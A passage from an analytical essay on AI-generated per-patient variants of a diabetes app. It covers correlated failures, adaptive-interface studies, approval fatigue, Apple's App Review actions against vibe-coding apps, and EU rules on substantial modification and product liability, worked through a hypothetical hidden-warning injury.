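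If patients' variants fail independently, variation changes how the harm is distributed. Suppose each of 10,000 patients has a variant with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing this week. On average, ten patients have a failure. If everyone runs the same program and it has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing for all of them, the average is also ten, but in most weeks nobody has a problem and in a rare week all 10,000 do. Failures in all 10,000 at once can overwhelm clinics, while about ten a week are easier to cope with but also easier to miss.

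However, variants from one generator don't fail independently. Even programs written by different AI models fail together more often than they would by chance. If the generator handles midnight incorrectly in 3,000 variants, the same fault exists in 3,000 different pieces of code. Patients may discover it on different days, and engineers can't fix it with a single patch. The fault then has some of the reach of the CrowdStrike failure but takes longer to diagnose. The base and the checker are also identical for everyone, so a bad update to either could still affect every patient at once.

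### When a familiar screen changes

A correct variant can also make the app harder to use. In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), Leah Findlater and Joanna McGrenere tested menus whose top four items were fixed, chosen by the participant, or chosen by the software from recent and frequent use. The 27 participants were faster with the fixed menu than with the one the software kept changing, and most preferred the menu they could change themselves. The study compared simple menus in a laboratory, but the likely explanation, that people learn where things are and stop searching for them, applies to the diabetes app too.

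Personalisation can still be worth the disruption. In a 2008 study, Krzysztof Gajos, Jacob Wobbrock and Daniel Weld gave people with motor impairments a one-time set of tests and used software to generate an interface for each person from the results. The participants worked 26% faster and made 73% fewer errors with these interfaces than with the manufacturers' standard ones. The software did not keep rearranging the interfaces afterwards.

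The two studies support fitting the screen once and then leaving it alone. The nurse may gain a lot from her first variant but lose some of that benefit if the generator moves her buttons every week. The company should rewrite her screen when she asks or when her treatment or abilities change, and let her preview and decline any change that isn't needed for safety.

A rollback also changes the screen suddenly, and a patient with poor eyesight who has used large buttons for a year may be unable to read the standard version. The company could test three fallbacks, one with ordinary text, one with large text and one for screen readers, and let patients practise with theirs in advance. Unless the fault is dangerous, the base should switch only after the patient has finished entering her meal and her glucose is back in range.

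## Who approves a variant and who is liable for it

A nurse who can preview a new screen and decline it has some control over her own software. The app's maker, the platform that distributes it and the regulator could also approve new screens. They differ in what they can see, how fast they can act and what they can refuse.

| Approver | What they can see | How fast they can act | What they can refuse |
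|---|---|---|---|
| User | The finished screen and her own needs, but not other people's variants | Seconds | Her own variant |
| Developer | The code, the version records and all users' complaints | A second with a checker, ten minutes with a human reviewer | Any variant, instruction or model version |
| Platform | The submitted app and the developer's description of it | 1.5 days on average at Apple | The app, an update or the developer's whole account |
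| Regulator | The maker's evidence and reports of harm | 90 days is FDA's goal for a 510(k) | The sale of the product, or a plan for changing it |

Only the user and the developer can stop a single variant before it runs. The user knows her own circumstances; a nurse, for example, knows that she swapped shifts this week. The developer can compare variants from 10,000 patients, but it also has a commercial interest in releasing them. The platform and the regulator are more independent, but neither receives individual variants. They can approve only the parts that stay the same across variants, such as the shared base, the permitted scope and the checker.

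### Whether a user's approval is a real control

People pay little attention to requests they see often. In a 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, only 17% of participants paid attention to the list of what an app could access that Android showed before installation. Only 3% of the 308 people in an online survey correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Experts also tire of alerts. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts.

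Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. An approval step is useful only if people refuse bad changes at a higher rate than good ones. Suppose ten of the diabetes app's 10,000 weekly variants are dangerous. If patients refuse 7% of variants regardless of quality, they stop fewer than one dangerous variant a week and turn down about 700 good ones. If they refuse 70% of the dangerous variants and still refuse 7% of the good ones, they stop seven dangerous variants a week but turn down about 100 good ones for each.

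Patients who preview a variant might catch 70% of the faults that the preview reveals, such as tiny text. They can't catch that share of faults like a "Now" label above an hour-old reading, because the preview looks correct.

Warnings work better when they are rare and specific. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Firefox users ignored about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings, while Chrome users ignored 70% of security certificate warnings, which often have a harmless cause. A patient may likewise take one request a year seriously but tap through 52 a year. The company can therefore use her approval as evidence that she likes a layout, but not that the layout is safe.

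### Approving each change or only the limits

One argument for having a person approve each change is that limits written before the variants exist can miss problems. For example, the diabetes app's permitted scope allows a cheerful greeting even when glucose is low, a mismatch that a clinician looking at the screen might notice. Approving each change also establishes who allowed it, which matters after an accident.

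Those who want people to approve only the limits can reply that reviewing every variant of this one app would take 48 full-time staff, who would tire like anyone else. Specialists could instead spend weeks on one set of limits. FDA's plans for device changes and aviation's user-modifiable software both rely on limits approved in advance.

The choice depends largely on whether a reviewer would notice what the limits miss. Claude Code users seem to move from approving each step to watching and intervening as they gain experience, according to figures Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let it work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Watching and intervening works better for a programmer at a desk than for a patient,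 who may be asleep when her glucose falls.

A company can approve most changes automatically and send a few kinds to a clinician. If each patient has two such changes a year and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take about 3,300 hours a year, or roughly two full-time clinicians. This is affordable, but it works only if the limits correctly identify which changes need a clinician.

### Apple's App Review

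Apple reviews apps and updates before they reach the App Store. As of April 2026, Rule 2.5.2 of its *App Review Guidelines* prohibits apps from downloading or running code that adds or changes features. It makes a limited exception for apps that teach programming, if users can view and edit all the source code. The rule makes sense for a fixed program, since a review is of little use if the developer can replace the program afterwards.

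*Vibe coding* apps, which use AI to build other apps, conflict with Apple's App Store guideline 2.5.2. One of them, Anything, launched on the iPhone in November 2025 and let users create and preview apps on the phone. Apple began blocking its updates in December, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026). Apple also blocked updates to two others, Replit and Vibecode. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) relayed a report that Apple was close to approving both if they made changes. Replit would have to open generated apps in an external browser instead of inside its own app, and Vibecode would have to stop generating software for Apple devices. Apple cited guideline 2.5.2 and said it had no rule specifically against vibe coding.

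Anything then submitted an update that moved its previews to a browser, but Apple rejected the update and removed the app on 26 March. AppleInsider's *Vibe coding app's victory lap cut very short by the App Store* reported that the app returned on 3 April but soon became unavailable again. In May, Replit published its first update in four months. AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update* (2026) notes that neither company explained what had changed.

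9to5Mac thinks Apple accepts apps that help people build other apps, but not apps that change their own behaviour by running code Apple hasn't reviewed. The diabetes app would be the second kind if it ran free code. Moving its screens to a browser might satisfy Apple, but then the shared base could no longer draw the low-glucose warning on top of them.

Blocking updates is also a poor way to control a product that is already in use. Tsai asked in *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* why Apple blocked only the updates if the apps already broke a longstanding rule. People who had installed Replit kept the version Apple objected to and went four months without fixes.

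Rule 4.7 offers another route by allowing HTML5 and JavaScript mini apps, chatbots and plug-ins that are not part of the program Apple reviews. The developer is responsible for all of them and must provide an index that links to each one. The app also needs the user's explicit consent "in each instance" before it shares data or privacy permissions with any of them. Applied literally to the diabetes app, this would add about 1,400 index entries a day and could give every patient a weekly consent request, which would encourage patients to approve without reading. A catalogue message drawn by a fixed renderer fits the guidelines better, because Apple can review the renderer and the message is data.

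Apple's guidelines also require developers to describe new features specifically, so "the app redesigns itself for each patient" would probably be too vague. Apple accepts drug-dosage calculators only if they come from approved bodies, such as drug makers and hospitals, or have approval from the FDA or an equivalent regulator.

Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026) quotes Apple as saying that it had processed an average of 378,000 submissions a week over 12 weeks. Reviews took 1.5 days on average and 14 hours for minor updates, although some developers reported waiting weeks. The diabetes app's 10,000 weekly variants would increase Apple's workload by less than 3%, but a service that produced 10 million variants a day would submit 185 times as many programs as Apple now handles.

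Faster review would not help if reviewers and users saw different programs. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED investigation into a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains. Some of the apps posed as services such as language lessons. When someone installed one, a server selected either the harmless version or one that made explicit images from users' photos, based on details such as the person's location and language. *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) reports that Apple updated its guidelines on 16 October to strengthen protections against deceptive review practices. Tsai argues that App Review still can only punish such deception afterwards, not prevent it.

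A generator that isn't designed to deceive reviewers creates the same difficulty, because one reviewer's copy doesn't show what other users will get. Apple's strongest penalty is to close a developer's entire account. Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review, complained that one termination notice named no app, build or date. A medical company that received such a notice wouldn't know which variant to fix, and its patients could lose access to updates for the shared base.

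### Substantial modification in three EU laws

Suppose the company also sells its app in the European Union. Three EU laws use the term *substantial modification* for a change large enough to have legal consequences, but each defines it differently. The AI Act covers AI systems, the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected products, and the revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm.

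| Law | When a change is substantial | How planning affects it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The maker did not plan it in the first conformity assessment, and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose | A planned change is not substantial | From 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |
| Cyber Resilience Act | It affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the intended purpose | Planning does not excuse a higher security risk | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
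| Product Liability Directive | Product-safety law treats it as substantial. Without such a threshold, it must change performance, purpose or type unexpectedly and also change or increase the hazard | A foreseen change does not meet the second test, but the maker remains liable | To products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 |

A *conformity assessment* is the check that a product meets EU requirements before it goes on sale. The AI Act requires a new one after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the maker determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. This is close to FDA's approach, and a plan to "improve screens for patients" would probably be too vague under the AI Act as well. A new model version changes the AI system itself, while a new reminder screen may be only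 the system's output.

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI. The start date would move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical-device regulation, so it would not apply to the diabetes app. It would matter to a company selling, for example, a household budgeting app that regenerates itself. The Act's preamble explains that visual improvements are generally not substantial modifications, but that adding an input field could be one, because attackers can enter malicious data in it. A generator that adds input fields every week could therefore make substantial modifications repeatedly. The maker's best defence is to have the shared base validate every field the catalogue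 allows and to include all those fields in the original risk assessment.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *liability for defective products* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not negligent. It treats software as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the start date as 9 December. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, but the law treats a substantially modified product as a new one. An app released in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if it is substantially modified in 2027.

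Under the new directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or substantial modifications within its control, which includes changes it makes, authorises or consents to. Planning a change can therefore spare a company a new assessment without reducing its liability. Official approval of the plan doesn't remove liability either. A manufacturer has a defence if complying with legal requirements caused the defect, but an approved plan normally permits a change rather than requiring it.

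### A warning hidden at the patient's request

Suppose a patient finds the low-glucose warning embarrassing in meetings and asks the app to hide it. The permitted scope forbids this, but an oversight in the shared base lets a full-screen "focus mode" cover the warning. The generator turns this mode on, the checker accepts the screen, and the patient taps "Approve". Two weeks later, her glucose falls to 54, but focus mode hides the warning, and she faints and breaks her wrist.

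No court has yet applied the new directive to such a case. The first issue is whether the app was defective, which depends on the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, not on what this patient asked for. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, and how the ability to acquire new features affected the product. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. A glucose app with a hidden low-glucose warning would probably be defective.

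The company would then be the main party liable. It supplied the generator, the base and the checker, so the variant was within its control. It would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, since a tester could have turned on focus mode and seen the warning disappear. Terms and conditions wouldn't help either, because a company can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person.

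**The patient** doesn't become the manufacturer by asking for the change. Someone who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if they do so outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it or put it into service commercially. But a court may reduce the patient's compensation if she was partly at fault, for example from €20,000 to €15,000 if it attributes a quarter of the damage to her. The company would have a stronger case for a reduction if it had told her plainly that she would get no warning of low glucose. Her approval would be weak evidence that she understood the risk if the request read "Use focus mode?" and was one of 52 that year.

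**The model's vendor** might also be liable if the model counts as a defective component that made the app defective. The patient could then claim the full amount from either company, and the companies could divide it between themselves. The vendor has a defence if the defect came from the app's design or from instructions the app maker gave it. Both grounds are plausible here, since the base allowed the warning to be covered.

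**The app store** is less exposed to liability if it acts only as an intermediary. It can become liable for failing to identify a responsible business in the EU within a month of the patient's request, but only if it presented the app as its own or as coming from a seller under its control.

Small changes in the facts could change the result considerably.

| What happened instead | Likely result |
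|---|---|
| Her partner asked for the change on her phone | The company's liability stays the same, because a third party's actions do not reduce it |
| She used her own coding agent to alter the app without the company's consent | The company has a much better defence, because it did not make or authorise the change |
| A clinic substantially modified the app without the company's consent and supplied it to patients commercially | The clinic becomes liable as a manufacturer |
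| A bill splitter overcharged her by €20 | She has no claim under this directive, which does not cover purely financial losses |

The second row is less certain than it looks. A manufacturer doesn't consent to a modification just by making it technically possible, but it may retain control of a product as long as it can send updates. A company that advertises that users can rewrite its app with their own agents would find it harder to deny that it consented to their changes.

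### What each party needs from the records

The claimant first needs enough evidence to make her claim plausible. Her medical record, her glucose readings and a copy of her request might be enough. The court can then require the company to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the case, and to present it in an easily understood form. She needs a picture of the screen as it appeared that evening and an explanation of what the app should have displayed, because she could learn little from a digest and a file of JavaScript.

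The person who approves a variant needs to know exactly what she approved. Besides the version record, the company should keep the wording of the request, the preview, any alternatives offered, how long the request was on screen, and how many other requests she received that month. If she tapped "Approve" after half a second, the record weakens the claim that she accepted the risk, though it may also suggest that she was careless.

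A court must presume that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product lacks logging that the law requires. If a case's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely. The company can contest these presumptions, but it would have little evidence to do so if it kept a signed provenance record and discarded the code.

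An investigator needs to reproduce the failure, which requires the version record to identify the program, the glucose readings with their times, and the phone's text size and screen dimensions. They then need to search other patients' variants for the same use of focus mode.

That search could affect later claims. Under the directive, a court may find a product defective without direct proof if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Claimants could argue that all variants written under the same faulty instructions form a series, and the company could reply that each program is different. The claimants' argument seems stronger when the variants share the part that failed, as they do here.

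A regulator needs to know the approved limits, the tests that supported them, how many variants a fault affected, and when the company found the fault, warned patients and repaired the app. It also needs records of rejected variants and near misses, because a sudden doubling in rejected screens may indicate a problem with the generator before anyone gets hurt. It rarely needs to know why one patient disliked an alert.

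These records have to last for years. The AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but a patient can generally start a product-liability claim up to ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear, as long as she does so within three years of learning about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but smaller updates do not. Protecting privacy is harder than storing the records, although EU data-protection law lets a company refuse to erase data it needs for legal claims. The company should seal older records and let staff open them only for a claim or an investigation, so that its engineers can't look up the patient's treatment for as long as the nurse's screen is kept.
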